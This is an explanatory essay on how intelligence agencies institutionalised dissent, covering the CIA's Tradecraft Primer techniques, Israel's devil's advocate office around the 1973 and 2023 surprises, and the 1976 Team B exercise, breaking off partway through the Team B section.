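# How intelligence agencies institutionalised dissent: the CIA Tradecraft Primer, Team B, the CIA Red Cell and Israel's devil's advocate office

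## The 2009 Tradecraft Primer and its techniques for challenging a consensus

Institutionalised dissent is the practice of assigning people to argue against their organisation's judgement, whether or not they disagree with it. Intelligence agencies have tried it repeatedly. Their analysts estimate what foreign governments can and intend to do, usually from partial evidence and sometimes from evidence that an adversary planted. Colleagues who work on one question for years tend to settle on one answer, and they are also the people best placed to notice if that answer is wrong.

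The *Tradecraft Primer*, a Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) handbook whose public edition dates from 2009, sets out procedures that let any analyst challenge a consensus without a special office. Earlier, Israeli military intelligence had opened a standing devil's advocate office after Egypt and Syria surprised it in October 1973. In 1976 the US government let panels of outside experts, known as Team B, write rival estimates of Soviet strategic forces. The CIA founded its Red Cell, a small unit that writes unconventional papers, within days of the attacks of 11 September 2001. The *Primer* has the clearest definitions of the four, and they help distinguish the three older arrangements.

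### Groupthink and mind-set

In *Victims of Groupthink* (1972), the psychologist Irving Janis gave the word groupthink its current meaning, the tendency of a cohesive group to value agreement above testing its own judgement. Its members censor themselves, take one another's silence for consent and pressure anyone who objects. One of his cases was the failed Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961, which President Kennedy's advisers let go ahead although some of them had doubts.

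A mind-set, the assumptions and expectations through which an analyst reads new information, can belong to one person working alone. Richards Heuer, a CIA veteran whose work supplied much of the theory behind the agency's techniques, compared it in *Keeping an Open Mind* to a lens that resists change once formed. He also compared memory to a spider's web. An analyst who often connects the same points wears a path between them, and information off that path is less likely to come to mind.

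Groupthink and mind-set need different remedies. In groupthink, someone has doubts but keeps quiet, so permission to speak may be enough. When everyone sincerely reads the evidence through the same assumptions, someone has to build the opposing case from scratch. An assigned critic might help with either problem, but would have a different job in each.

Janis aimed most of his remedies at the leader and at the way the group meets. He wanted leaders to ask every member for objections and to withhold their own preferences at the start. Separate groups should work on the same question under different chairmen. Members should discuss the group's thinking with trusted colleagues, and outside experts should challenge it. Somebody should play devil's advocate at each meeting. The group should study its rivals' warning signals at length and, after reaching a provisional decision, hold a "second-chance"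 meeting to air remaining doubts. Devil's advocacy was only one of these measures, and Janis was wary of its becoming a ritual. Lyndon Johnson's circle had kept a few regular doubters on Vietnam, whose objections everyone could predict and discount.

No evidence has turned up that Janis's book on groupthink influenced the debate of 1974–75 over whether US intelligence should appoint devil's advocates, although the book appeared a year before the 1973 war and the CIA's in-house journal reviewed it in 1974. Officials in that debate complained of preconceptions and of a consensus that reinforced itself. Calling the agencies' devil's advocates a remedy for groupthink is therefore partly a later interpretation. The earlier emphasis on preconceptions remains in the CIA's *A Tradecraft Primer*, whose introduction begins under the heading "The 'Mind-Set' Challenge".

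### Twelve techniques in three groups

The primer had an earlier edition before the public one of March 2009. The Sherman Kent School, the CIA's training school for analysts, was already using a primer with the same title when the Defense Intelligence Agency's companion to it, *A Tradecraft Primer* (2008), appeared in March 2008. The companion covers more basic tasks, such as checking a source's access or drawing up a timeline.

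After the intelligence failures over the September 2001 attacks and Iraq's weapons, Congress used the 2004 intelligence reform act to require alternative analysis. Under a 2007 directive, analysts had to use structured analytic techniques where possible. These are written, step-by-step procedures that make an analyst's reasoning visible and open to challenge. The CIA's Tradecraft Primer describes twelve such techniques.

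| Group | Aim | Techniques |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic | Make assumptions, evidence and logic visible | Key assumptions check; quality of information check; indicators or signposts of change; analysis of competing hypotheses |
| Contrarian | Challenge current thinking | Devil's advocacy; Team A/Team B; high-impact/low-probability analysis; "What If?" analysis |
| Imaginative thinking | Produce new perspectives and scenarios | Brainstorming; outside-in thinking; red team analysis; alternative futures analysis |

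The CIA classes red team analysis as an imaginative thinking technique, though writers often count it among the contrarian ones. The CIA's classification makes sense because a red team in this sense works out how an adversary would see the matter. It does not set out to prove colleagues wrong, and may end up agreeing with them. The confusion is understandable, since the 2004 act gave "red team analysis" as the common name for alternative analysis of every kind, and the US Army uses "red teaming" for almost any organised challenge to a plan.

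The two less familiar contrarian techniques start from an event that analysts consider unlikely. In high-impact/low-probability analysis, they define the event, trace one or more plausible paths to it and list the signs that events are starting to follow each path. In "What If?" analysis, they assume the event has already happened and work backwards to explain how it came about. This lets them avoid arguing over whether it will happen, an argument in which a strong mind-set usually prevails.

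### How the procedures work

Devil's advocacy is for a single dominant view. It suits questions on which an agency cannot afford to be wrong, and views that nobody has seriously questioned for some time. An analyst with private doubts may volunteer for the role, or a manager may assign it. The advocate then proceeds as follows:

1. Set out the mainline judgement (the view that the agency currently holds), the assumptions under it and the evidence for it.
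2. Choose the assumptions, stated or unstated, that look easiest to challenge.
3. Go back through the information for doubtful sources, large gaps and signs of deception.
4. Bring out the evidence that contradicts the judgement or would support a different one.
5. Show colleagues the flaws and, if they are serious, write a separate paper that argues for the other conclusion.
6. Label that paper as devil's advocacy and restate the official view in it, so that no reader mistakes one for the other.

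The procedure leaves open whether the majority is right. Afterwards, the agency may be more confident in its judgement, keep it but do more work on a weak point, or change it or attach heavier caveats. The *Red Team Handbook* (2012), a US Army manual from the University of Foreign Military and Cultural Studies, has a blunter version taken from Morgan Jones's book *The Thinker's Toolkit*. The user takes a stated belief and tries to prove its opposite, first from the same evidence and then from new evidence. This version is quicker to teach, but it commits the advocate to a conclusion before the review begins, whereas the CIA's steps let the advocate stop after finding that an assumption is weak.

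Team A/Team B analysis is used when two or more strong views on a question already exist. Each team builds the best case for its own hypothesis by reviewing the information that supports it, identifying missing information that would strengthen it, and writing out its assumptions, its main evidence and the logic that joins them. The teams then debate before a "jury of peers", in the words of the Army manual, which reuses much of the CIA's text here. They present their cases, criticise each other's arguments and respond to the criticism. The jurors question both sides, weigh the cases and recommend further research or collection. Because the process takes a great deal of analysts' time, the Army manual reserves it for long-running policy issues, decisions with far-reaching consequences and disputes that have stopped agencies from cooperating. A manager can also make analysts argue the side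 they reject, to make them more aware of their own mind-sets.

The Primer warns that analysts confuse Team A/Team B analysis with devil's advocacy, typically by drafting a "Team B" paper that only attacks one prevailing view. A policymaker who receives two matched papers will reasonably suppose that the experts are divided, perhaps evenly. If one paper came from people told to disagree, the agency has reported a split that does not exist. The technique's name adds to the problem because it comes from the 1976 exercise on Soviet forces.

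Red team analysis addresses another error, the assumption that a foreign leader will reason as the analyst would. The CIA asks for a team of people who know the adversary's language and culture, preferably from experience, and who work apart from the regular analysts. They put themselves in the adversary's position and write first-person questions, such as "How would I take this news?", "What would worry me personally?" and "Whose advice would I ask?" Then they draft policy papers like those the adversary's own staff might write, including recommendations and decisions. The technique is best suited to assessments that already contain confident statements about what an adversary will do. Its weakness is that a team that misunderstands the adversary will write a vivid but inaccurate paper.

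### Devil's advocacy on Iraq's weapons

In October 2002 the US intelligence agencies issued a National Intelligence Estimate, their joint written judgement on a major question, which held that Iraq was continuing its programmes for weapons of mass destruction. After the 2003 invasion, inspectors found no stockpiles of chemical or biological weapons and no active nuclear programme. Applying the CIA's steps to the estimate is easy with this knowledge, which no devil's advocate had in 2002, so the exercise illustrates the method but is not evidence that it would have worked.

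The advocate begins with the mainline judgement that Iraq has chemical and biological weapons, is rebuilding its nuclear programme and is hiding both. The evidence includes Iraq's record of deceiving UN inspectors in the 1990s, old stocks it never accounted for, its purchases of high-strength aluminium tubes, satellite images of suspicious trucks at depots, and a defector code-named Curveball who described mobile biological laboratories. The most promising target is the unstated assumption that a government with nothing to hide would have cooperated, and that missing records therefore mean hidden weapons.

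The advocate next examines the information itself. German intelligence controlled access to Curveball, and the CIA had not interviewed him. Specialists at the US Department of Energy thought the tubes were poorly suited to uranium centrifuges, and the tubes matched the casings of an artillery rocket that Iraq already made. American satellites had begun to photograph the suspected chemical sites more often, so some of the apparent rise in activity came from more frequent photography. Analysts had considered at length whether Iraq was deceiving them by concealing weapons. The advocate asks instead whether Iraq might want its enemies to suspect it of having weapons that it lacked.

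This leads to a rival account in which Iraq destroyed its stocks in 1991, kept poor records of doing so, and preferred to leave some doubt about its weapons rather than look weak to Iran. Part of this account had evidence to support it, because Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and the former head of the weapons programmes, told UN inspectors in 1995 that he had ordered the weapons destroyed. The paper is circulated with the label "devil's advocate" and the official judgement restated at the top.

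An honest devil's advocate in 2002 would probably not have overturned the estimate, because this case mostly weakens the evidence for weapons and does little to show that Iraq had none. The more likely result would have been stronger caveats, which would still have been useful. The estimate had also already drawn sincere dissent. The State Department's intelligence bureau rejected the nuclear judgement in the document itself, and the Energy Department rejected the argument based on the tubes. An assigned critic would have had the most to add on chemical and biological weapons, where there was no comparable opposition.

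### The evidence on whether the techniques help

Agencies adopted these methods largely because they looked sensible. Heuer observed in 2009 that no part of US intelligence had the charter or the resources to test them systematically. *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community* (Artner, Girven and Bruce, 2016), a study for the RAND Corporation, a research institute, found that still no agency routinely measured how the techniques affected its analysis.

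In their own pilot review, they found visible use of structured techniques in six of 29 CIA assessments from two weeks of July 2014, four of 14 products of the National Intelligence Council (the body that writes the joint estimates) from the same month, and eight of 20 CIA and Defense Intelligence Agency papers from 2013. Papers that used a technique considered a wider range of outcomes and generally separated assumptions from judgements more clearly, while the others tended to project present conditions into the future.

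That is modest support, because the reviewers judged quality by reading the papers and did not check whether forecasts came true, and the offices that chose to use a technique may already have been more careful. Most of the 18 papers relied on scenarios. Only two used a contrarian technique as the CIA defines it, one a Team A/Team B paper and the other a "What If?" exercise. None presented itself as devil's advocacy, though an advocate may have worked on a draft and left no trace in the text. Artner and colleagues could not tell from the Team A/Team B paper whether the analysts really disagreed, which is the confusion the CIA warns about.

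For his dissertation, *Improving the Analysis of Foreign Affairs*, Stephen Coulthart reviewed the research literature and surveyed 80 analysts at a US agency. One in three had never used the techniques. Analysts who had received training were more likely to use them (Cramér's V, a measure of association that runs from 0 to 1, was 0.41). Belief in the techniques' value was more weakly associated with use (0.23). Time pressure had no significant relation to use, although almost all of RAND's interviewees complained of a lack of time.

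Coulthart then reviewed research on twelve core techniques, using a random sample of more than 2,000 studies. He found moderate to strong evidence for three: brainstorming, analysis of competing hypotheses and devil's advocacy. He also concluded that conflict tends to improve analysis. His experiment with 21 graduate students supported his findings that face-to-face work lowers creativity and that weighing evidence matters more than seeking disconfirming evidence. It did not confirm the finding about conflict, so the case for devil's advocacy rests on the literature he reviewed.

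That literature is more divided than his verdict suggests. Artner and colleagues cite academic studies in which a devil's advocate did not lead people to genuinely re-examine their assumptions and sometimes left them more confident in the view they already preferred. The psychologist Charlan Nemeth has done the best-known work of this kind. In experiments she and her colleagues published in 2001, small groups discussed a problem while one member argued a minority position. Some groups believed the dissenter was sincere, while others knew the dissent was role-play. Sincere dissent prompted more original thinking, whereas people who faced a devil's advocate tended to think of more arguments for their own side. One experiment tried three versions of the role, varying what the group knew about the advocate's real opinion, and none matched sincere dissent.

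Much of the apparent conflict comes from the choice of comparison. Management researchers have usually compared devil's advocacy with groups that sought consensus, and it tends to do well. Nemeth compared it with sincere dissent. Assigned dissent can be better than none and still worse than the sincere kind. Her results also come from brief laboratory discussions, while an intelligence advocate may have weeks to work, access to the files and a written paper to present, so the size of the gap in an agency is unknown. The practical advice is easier to accept. Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018), a researcher's first-person essay drawing on work with juries and business groups, recommends debate with "a genuine dissenter" as a better safeguard than training. For a manager running a Team A/Team B exercise, this is a reason to staff each team with people who believe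 its case. Making analysts swap sides may teach them something about themselves, but it loses the sincerity that seems to influence others.

Welton Chang, Elissabeth Berdini, David Mandel and Philip Tetlock made a more general criticism in *Restructuring Structured Analytic Techniques in Intelligence* (2018). They argued that biases come in opposed pairs, but the techniques push in only one direction. A procedure that reduces overconfidence can therefore produce underconfidence, and nobody will know it has done so unless the effect is measured. They also doubted that breaking a problem into many small judgements makes the result more reliable, because each judgement adds its own random error. The first criticism applies strongly to devil's advocacy, which usually lowers confidence if it has any effect. Mandel and Alan Barnes had found in 2014 that a group of intelligence analysts were already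 underconfident in their strategic forecasts, and analysts like those would have needed a technique that raised their confidence.

Direct tests of accuracy have mostly concerned analysis of competing hypotheses, in which analysts score each piece of evidence against every explanation in a matrix. The early results that Artner and colleagues collected are mixed:

- In a study of 2000, structured hypothesis testing markedly improved military analysts' accuracy in one controlled experiment and had little effect in another.
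- In an experiment of 2004 by the Mitre Corporation, the matrix reduced confirmation bias only among people without an intelligence background.

A later trial was less favourable to the method. *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* (2018), by Mandel, Christopher Karvetski and Mandeep Dhami, compared analysts who had just trained in the method with others from the same cohort who had not. The untrained group was slightly more accurate. Adjusting the analysts' probabilities so that they added up properly, and then averaging them across people, cut the error by 61 per cent without any debate between analysts. The task had known probabilities and a closed set of answers, which suits arithmetic far better than a question about a foreign leader's intentions does. Still, this is among the few trials to test working analysts on a task with a right answer. No comparable evidence supports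 devil's advocacy as a way of making intelligence forecasts more accurate.

Defenders reply that accuracy is too narrow a test. Gustafson, in *Structured intelligence analysis for the modern military*, values the techniques for "what they make visible", because a commander who can see the assumptions and the rejected alternatives can judge how much to rely on an estimate. Tetlock had shown in 2005 that working through scenarios made predictions worse. Heuer and Randolph Pherson, who wrote the standard textbook on the techniques, answered that agencies use scenarios to prepare policymakers for several futures rather than to pick one. The reply is fair within limits, but anyone who promotes a technique as a cure for bias should still offer some evidence that it reduced bias.

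In *Aligning Forecasting Methods to Support Intelligence Community Analytic Tradecraft*, Stebbins, Dictus and Gistaro (2026) argue that aligning structured methods more closely with forecasting would improve analysts' judgements about the future. For devil's advocacy, this could simply mean having analysts write down a probability before and after reading the advocate's paper, then scoring both once the outcome is known.

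## Israel's devil's advocate office after the 1973 war

### The Concept and the surprise of October 1973

At about 2 p.m. on Yom Kippur, 6 October 1973, Egypt and Syria attacked Israeli forces along the Suez Canal and on the Golan Heights. Israeli military intelligence, which estimated the risk of war for the government, had rated that risk as low until dawn that day.

Israelis call military intelligence's reasoning before the war "the Concept". According to Uri Bar-Joseph's Hebrew essay *Between Two Failures* (2025), it held that Egypt could not hope to retake the Sinai while Israel controlled the air. To break that control, Egypt would have to bomb Israel's air bases, as Israel had bombed Egypt's in 1967, but it lacked the long-range strike aircraft to do so. Syria would not go to war alone, so neither country would attack until Egypt received the aircraft. These premises came from good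 sources inside Egypt, who were agents of the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service. The best placed was Ashraf Marwan, a son-in-law of the late President Nasser and a close aide to his successor, Anwar Sadat.

In late October 1972, Sadat told his high command that he would go to war without waiting for more weapons, and the Mossad's sources supplied the record of the meeting. Eli Zeira, the chief of military intelligence, and Yona Bandman, the head of its Egyptian branch, refused to believe he would. Israelis assumed that an Arab victory meant recovering the lost territory by force. Brookings' *The fog of certainty* (2017) explains that Sadat's military aim was only to seize some ground and hold it for a few days, after which the superpowers might step in and force negotiations.

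In April 1973 Marwan and other agents warned of an attack in mid-May. None came, because Syria had asked for time to improve its air defences, and the lack of an attack strengthened belief in the Concept. When Syria massed troops on the Golan that September, analysts thought it wanted revenge after Israel shot down 12 Syrian jets. They took Egypt's unprecedented build-up along the canal for an exercise, and when the details stopped fitting an exercise, they decided that Egypt feared an Israeli attack. On 5 October Israeli codebreakers read a cable in which Iraq's ambassador in Moscow reported that Egypt and Syria had told the Soviet Union they were about to go to war. Zeira delayed passing it to the army's chief of staff.

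Some of his subordinates had read the signs correctly. Lieutenant Benjamin Siman-Tov, a junior intelligence officer in Southern Command, wrote in the first days of October that the exercise might be cover for an attack, but his superior did not forward his papers to headquarters. Albert Sudai, who ran the political desk in Bandman's own branch, spent a week warning every forum he could reach. Several branch heads and the commander of the signals intelligence unit also expected war. Bar-Joseph found that analysts could mostly speak freely inside the research department, despite occasional pressure to conform. Zeira gave the cabinet a firm forecast of no war and did not mention the dispute.

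### The Agranat Commission's two kinds of remedy

Prime Minister Golda Meir appointed a commission of inquiry under Shimon Agranat, the president of the Supreme Court. Its first report, in April 1974, ended the careers of Zeira and of the chief of staff, David Elazar. The commission also blamed the structure, in which a single body estimated the risk of war for the whole state. Jonathan Roll (2025), in *Who Should Provide Israel with Strategic Warning?*, lists its four structural recommendations:

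- an intelligence adviser to the prime minister from outside the army
- a stronger research unit at the Foreign Ministry, responsible for political analysis
- an analysis unit in the Mossad
- a military intelligence branch that confined its research to military matters.

Successive governments carried out only part of this. The Mossad and the Foreign Ministry took on more analysis, but military intelligence kept the leading role in producing estimates. Zvi Zamir, who had headed the Mossad in 1973, blamed military intelligence for resisting the changes, and ministers who did not want the prime minister to gain power over intelligence.

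Having more agencies produce estimates also helped less than the commission had hoped. In his Hebrew essay on the *"Perfect Storm"* of 2023, Yossi Kuperwasser (2025), a former head of the research division, counts at least five bodies with some responsibility for warning of an attack from Gaza that year. All five were wrong about Gaza, and Israeli agencies generally used similar information and methods.

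Military intelligence also adopted remedies within its own ranks, including the control department. In response to what had happened to Siman-Tov, it required anyone who disagreed with an official assessment to circulate an "other opinion" paper. Analysts also listed enemy preparations that would oblige them to issue a warning even if they could think of an innocent explanation. These two measures would have helped in October 1973, when there was sincere dissent and there were many signs of an attack. The control department was meant for cases where nobody disagreed.

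### How the control department works

Israelis know the office better as *Ipcha Mistabra*, an Aramaic phrase from Talmudic argument meaning "the opposite appears to be so". The colonel who heads it reports directly to the chief of military intelligence and works outside the research division, whose work the office criticises. The Cipher Brief, an American security publication, reported after 2023 that the office had shrunk to a handful of staff. But historian Eyal Pascovich's 2018 study of the Israeli experience gave its size as two officers throughout, so it may always have been small. The "tenth man rule", which requires one adviser to disagree whenever nine agree, comes from the novel *World War Z* and is not a documented Israeli procedure.

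David Sternberg, David Siman-Tov and Doron Matza's *Devil's Advocate* (2022), a Hebrew study from the army's publishing house, describes four approaches the department has used.

| Approach | Position towards the mainline judgement | Product | Main quality it demands |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Ipcha Mistabra* | The exact opposite | A complete opposing case | Imagination |
| Shadow | An independent reading, which may agree | A complete parallel assessment | Rigour |
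| Alternative thinking | Neither parallel nor opposite; looks for blind spots | A complete case on a different line | Imagination |
| Peer review | None; examines the existing argument | Comments on strengths, weaknesses and unclear points | Rigour |

An *ipcha* paper must open with a short statement of the view it opposes. This can be hard to write because official assessments are often too vague to contradict. For example, a forecaster who says that war has become more likely because of the risk of miscalculation can claim to be correct whether or not war follows. The department then collects every fact and argument for the opposite conclusion and leaves out whatever contradicts it, as a lawyer does for a client. This is more one-sided than the CIA's procedure.

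Sternberg and colleagues illustrated the method with a hypothetical forecast by the research division that Hamas would not launch an offensive in the coming summer. The devil's advocate department would then have to argue that Hamas did intend to fight. Their book appeared the year before Hamas attacked, and they thanked the chief of military intelligence, Aharon Haliva, for supporting its publication. In September 2022 Haliva publicly predicted at least five more years of quiet in Gaza.

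A shadow assessment requires the same raw intelligence that the regular analysts see. Yossi Ben-Ari, a former senior officer, wrote in 2020 about a review he had carried out early in the second intifada, the Palestinian uprising that began in September 2000. The leaders of military intelligence held that Yasser Arafat had instigated it. Ben-Ari spent about a month shut in a room, searching all the evidence for an order from Arafat to start the uprising or carry out attacks. He found none and concluded that the leaders' claim was unfounded. His account is a participant's memory from two decades later, and the absence of an order in the files might only mean that Israel had failed to intercept one. Still, he was testing a claim that his superiors treated as settled, and he believed the conclusion he reached.

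The dissenting view is sometimes the reassuring one. Before Israel withdrew from southern Lebanon in May 2000, military intelligence expected Hezbollah to keep attacking across the border. Hezbollah did abduct three soldiers that October, but until the 2006 war the border was much quieter than the forecast implied. A paper opposing that forecast would have had to predict restraint, which is awkward for an office meant to prevent surprise attacks.

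The department can publish without first telling the analysts it criticises, which gets attention but loses goodwill. Its two officers depend on colleagues for information and access to meetings, and resentful analysts can withhold both. The department can instead show drafts to the analysts or write jointly with them. They may then accept more of the criticism, but the department may also soften it. The authors recommend something in between, and advise against writing too often on one subject because the analysts would stop believing that the criticism was objective.

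Under the method in *Devil's Advocate*, the decision-maker weighs the opposing cases and nobody has to reply. Kuperwasser says the department lost influence over the years mainly because readers knew that its opposite assessment was not necessarily its own opinion. One would expect this from Charlan Nemeth's experiments on assigned dissent. According to Kuperwasser, senior officers would have had to respond to an "other opinion" paper, which states what its author believes, but officers hardly ever wrote one.

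Sternberg and colleagues admit that many people doubt the department's value, including heads of the research bodies it reviews. They also ask whether counting its correct and incorrect papers is a sensible test. It is a poor test of pure *ipcha* papers, because an advocate who must always argue the opposite is right only when the analysts are wrong, so a high score would mainly show that the analysts did their jobs badly. A better test would be whether the papers led anyone to revise an assessment or look for missing information, but there is little public evidence that they did.

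### Was 1973 a case of groupthink?

The department makes most sense if a shared assumption caused the surprise of 1973. Using the record of Sadat's October 1972 meeting, an advocate could have written a paper arguing that Egypt would fight a limited war for a political purpose, even without the aircraft it lacked. Israeli intelligence would have had almost a year to circulate the paper and look for evidence against it.

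In *Was Groupthink Responsible for Israel's Surprise in the 1973 War*, the Israeli journalist Amir Oren (2023) argues that the commission chose the wrong assumption. Its mandate covered the approach to the war and the first three days of fighting, which conveniently kept Meir's diplomacy in the background. He says intelligence officers did debate their assumptions, such as whether Egypt had operational Scud missiles that could deter Israel in place of the aircraft. About thirty-six hours before the war, Israel's leaders stopped relying on the low-probability estimate and began to treat an attack as possible, but they decided against calling up the reserves because they believed the standing army could hold both fronts. Oren sees the groupthink in that belief and in the government's lack of urgency about negotiating over territory.

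Bar-Joseph's figures give Oren some support. When the fighting began, Israel had 188 tanks on the Golan instead of the usual 77, so the government had not simply ignored the warnings. But the low estimate still affected how far the leaders were willing to go, and Oren understates this. If he is right about the main error, a devil's advocate in intelligence would have been studying the enemy's army when the role required studying Israel's own. The control department writes about Israel's enemies, and those of its heads who tried to review operations or the army's own development struggled to win acceptance. Someone in the general staff or the cabinet would have had to play the role.

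Bar-Joseph places more weight on Zeira's conduct. In April 1973 Zeira had promised the cabinet several days' warning of any war. He relied on two listening devices, which Israel had planted to intercept communications between Egyptian headquarters, as insurance in case his estimate was wrong. In the days before the attack he refused to switch them on, although senior officers pressed him to. He let the country's leaders believe that the devices were working and had picked up nothing, which they took as evidence that Egypt was not preparing for war.

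Even an excellent paper on Sadat's intentions might not have outweighed that false reassurance. Asking whether the devices were on would have been more useful, but only someone cleared to know about them could have asked. That person would also have needed a way to reach the chief of staff or the defence minister without going through Zeira. The control department has a direct line to the holder of Zeira's post, so on Bar-Joseph's account its freedom to send papers to other decision-makers is the more valuable protection.

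Several analysts said openly that war was coming, so Janis's concept of groupthink, in which members suppress their doubts, describes them poorly. Zeira and Bandman had a rigid mind-set, and Zeira had the power to keep other views from the cabinet.

### The department before 7 October 2023

On 7 October 2023 Hamas, which ruled the Gaza Strip, broke through the border, killed about 1,200 people in southern Israel and abducted 251. Army investigators reported in February 2025 that Israeli military intelligence had believed Hamas could be restrained and was neither seeking nor preparing for a large war. They criticised a research culture that lacked doubt and argument. Israel had obtained versions of Hamas's plan for a mass assault in 2018 and 2022 and called it "Jericho Wall", but did not adopt it as a scenario to prepare for.

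The Jerusalem Post, citing the inquiries, reported that Hamas had come close to invading in April 2022, October 2022 and April 2023. Military intelligence learned this only during the war, from captured documents and prisoners. On the night before the attack, military intelligence and Southern Command received at least five warning signs, which officers explained away, according to Ynet's *There were 5 warning signs the night before the Hamas invasion*.

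The control department's actions that autumn are less certain, because the detailed account comes from its head. According to The Times of Israel's *Head of IDF Devil's Advocate Unit tried repeatedly in September to warn*, Channel 12 obtained a letter that the unnamed officer wrote on 3 December 2023. He said that in papers dated 21 and 26 September he had challenged the view that Hamas wanted quiet. He said he had repeated the argument at military intelligence's annual assessment session on 26 September and at a weekly discussion before its chief the next day. He wrote that the papers were "widely distributed among all decision-makers in the military and the political echelon".

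The public evidence for these warnings is the letter he wrote two months after the attack, not the papers themselves. The Cipher Brief also mentions two assessments from that September, though it may have relied on the same report. Kuperwasser wrote in 2025 that it was not known whether the department had published a different view of Hamas's intentions. Bar-Joseph knew of no middle-ranking or senior figure who had challenged the belief that Israel had deterred Hamas. Colleagues could easily check the letter's dates and named meetings, so the letter's writer probably did write the papers and speak at the meetings. His claim about distribution is weaker evidence, since sending a paper to every decision-maker does not show that any of them read it.

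His argument was partly right. He expected Hamas to start a confrontation soon because Israel and Saudi Arabia were moving towards normal relations and the rival Palestinian Authority was showing signs of recovery. The passages Channel 12 quoted do not forecast a mass ground assault or mention Jericho Wall. A commander who accepted them could reasonably have prepared for rocket fire and left the border thinly defended.

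By Kuperwasser's account, military intelligence did re-examine its view of Hamas that month. Yaron Finkelman, the head of Southern Command, asked it to do so about two weeks before the attack. Military intelligence gave the task to the head of the Palestinian section in the research division, who saw no reason to change the assessment. If this account and the letter are both accurate, Finkelman asked for a second opinion in the same fortnight that the department was circulating one, but the section that had written the original assessment carried out the review.

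Sincere dissent also failed. A non-commissioned officer in Unit 8200, the army's signals intelligence unit, had concrete evidence of Hamas's preparations, but she sent her warnings to only a few people and did not use the "other opinion" procedure. The department's head, if his letter is right, sent an argument about regional politics to a long distribution list. Together they might have made a much stronger case.

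The department also had little time to change a belief that had lasted for years, as its first reported paper came only sixteen days before the attack. Senior officers had repeated that belief in public, and their civilian superiors had adopted it in private policy. Nobody had to answer the papers, and readers could discount them as the product of an office whose job was to disagree. None of these explanations has direct proof, but they fit Kuperwasser's description of how the department had lost influence.

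Bar-Joseph and Kuperwasser disagree about how much analysis alone could have achieved. Bar-Joseph thinks 2023 was mainly a failure of collection, since Israel never obtained concrete information that Hamas had decided to carry out its plan. In 1973 it had comparable information but misjudged it. Kuperwasser replies, in effect, that Israel had enough information in 2023 and misunderstood it. On Bar-Joseph's view, a devil's advocate would have helped most by asking what Israel could not see in Gaza, early enough to send more collectors there. According to Roll, the intelligence officer of Southern Command complained in May 2023 that Unit 8200 was giving Gaza too little attention, but nobody closed the gaps.

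### Reforms and proposals since the attack

Kuperwasser reports that by 2025 military intelligence and the Shin Bet, the domestic security service, had begun to strengthen their internal review, but he does not say whether the control department gained staff or powers. He wants analysts to do more of this review themselves by stating their doubts and the probability of other outcomes in every assessment. In his example, analysts on the last night see a 30 per cent chance that the signs point to a limited ground attack, and a 70 per cent chance that any such attack will not come immediately. The chance of an imminent attack is then 0.3 × 0.3, or 9 per cent, which is low but high enough to justify waking the troops. He would also use artificial intelligence to search for contradictions between new information and the prevailing view.

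Other proposals concern who should make the national estimate. Roll calls for a thorough review of whether military intelligence should keep this role, but does not recommend taking it away. Sternberg and colleagues had already asked in 2022 whether the devil's advocate should move to the national level and have a basis in law. That would deal with the weakness evident in Bar-Joseph's account, because the advocate would no longer work for the person whose judgement he had to question.

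The changes reported in 2026 mostly concern field intelligence. Elisha Ben Kimon (2026), in *Military Intelligence moves to the battlefield*, reported that the branch was moving closer to combat units and trying to overcome the arrogance and false assumptions behind the failure. Arutz Sheva's Hebrew report on military intelligence's "quiet revolution" (2026) adds that battalions would have twice as many intelligence officers, and that forward branches would shorten the time between finding a target and firing on it. These changes may help with tactical warning, but Ofer Guterman, David Siman-Tov and Ehud Eran, in *How Did the Warning of War Disappear from Israel's Security Concept?*, trace the decline of strategic warning to the decades in which it ceased to be military intelligence's organising idea. Kuperwasser likewise blames a growing preference for supporting operations. More officers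 in battalions will not reverse the decline unless somebody has the time and standing to question what headquarters believes.

The chief of staff, Eyal Zamir, has announced a change that would make such errors less harmful. The army will base its readiness on what its enemies can do instead of on estimates of what they intend, according to The Jerusalem Post's *IDF to strengthen reserves, border communities after Oct. 7 review, chief says*. Forces on the Gaza border would then be ready even if the analysts were wrong about Hamas and nobody had listened to the control department. Kuperwasser, who also wants Israel to depend less on warning, acknowledges that this would significantly affect the size of the army.

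## The 1976 Team B exercise on Soviet strategic forces

In 1976 the US government asked outsiders to challenge the annual National Intelligence Estimate (NIE) on Soviet strategic forces, chiefly the nuclear weapons that could reach the United States. It gave them the same secret data as the analysts they were challenging. These outsiders sincerely thought the official view was wrong, whereas the officers of Israel's control department argued cases they might not believe.

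### A board that thought the estimates too low

During the late 1960s the Soviet Union built long-range missiles much faster than US intelligence had forecast. By the mid-1970s the United States was pursuing détente with the Soviet Union and negotiating limits on these weapons in the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT). The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board reviewed intelligence for the White House. Its members, a group of executives, retired officers and other public figures, suspected that US estimates still understated the Soviet threat.

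In August 1975 Admiral George Anderson, chairman of the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, proposed a "competitive analysis" to President Ford, according to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode Concerning Soviet Strategic Capability* (1978). William Colby, the Director of Central Intelligence (DCI), had his own plan for a devil's advocate. With the unanimous support of the other intelligence chiefs, he deflected the proposal by suggesting that the board first examine an estimate already in preparation. The board found weaknesses in the estimate and asked again in April 1976. George H. W. Bush, who had by then replaced Colby, agreed.

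Bush may have had little choice but to accept the exercise. Colby had ordered a study of the CIA's own record on Soviet air defence, missile accuracy and strategic objectives. *Team B* (Pipes, 1986) quotes the board's executive secretary as saying that the study condemned ten years of estimates so thoroughly that Bush had to agree. Richard Pipes, a Harvard historian of Russia, was hardly neutral, because he had led the most controversial of the panels that followed.

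### Three panels and a "lawyer's brief"

One panel examined Soviet defences against low-flying aircraft, and another examined the accuracy of Soviet missiles. The third, Pipes's panel, examined what Soviet leaders intended their forces to do, and "Team B" usually means this group. "Team A" was the group of civilian and military analysts already drafting the 1976 estimate under Howard Stoertz of the CIA. Their document covered far more than the panels' three questions, so the two sides never produced the matched papers that the later Team A/Team B technique requires. They worked mostly apart, exchanged drafts and then met for three formal confrontations.

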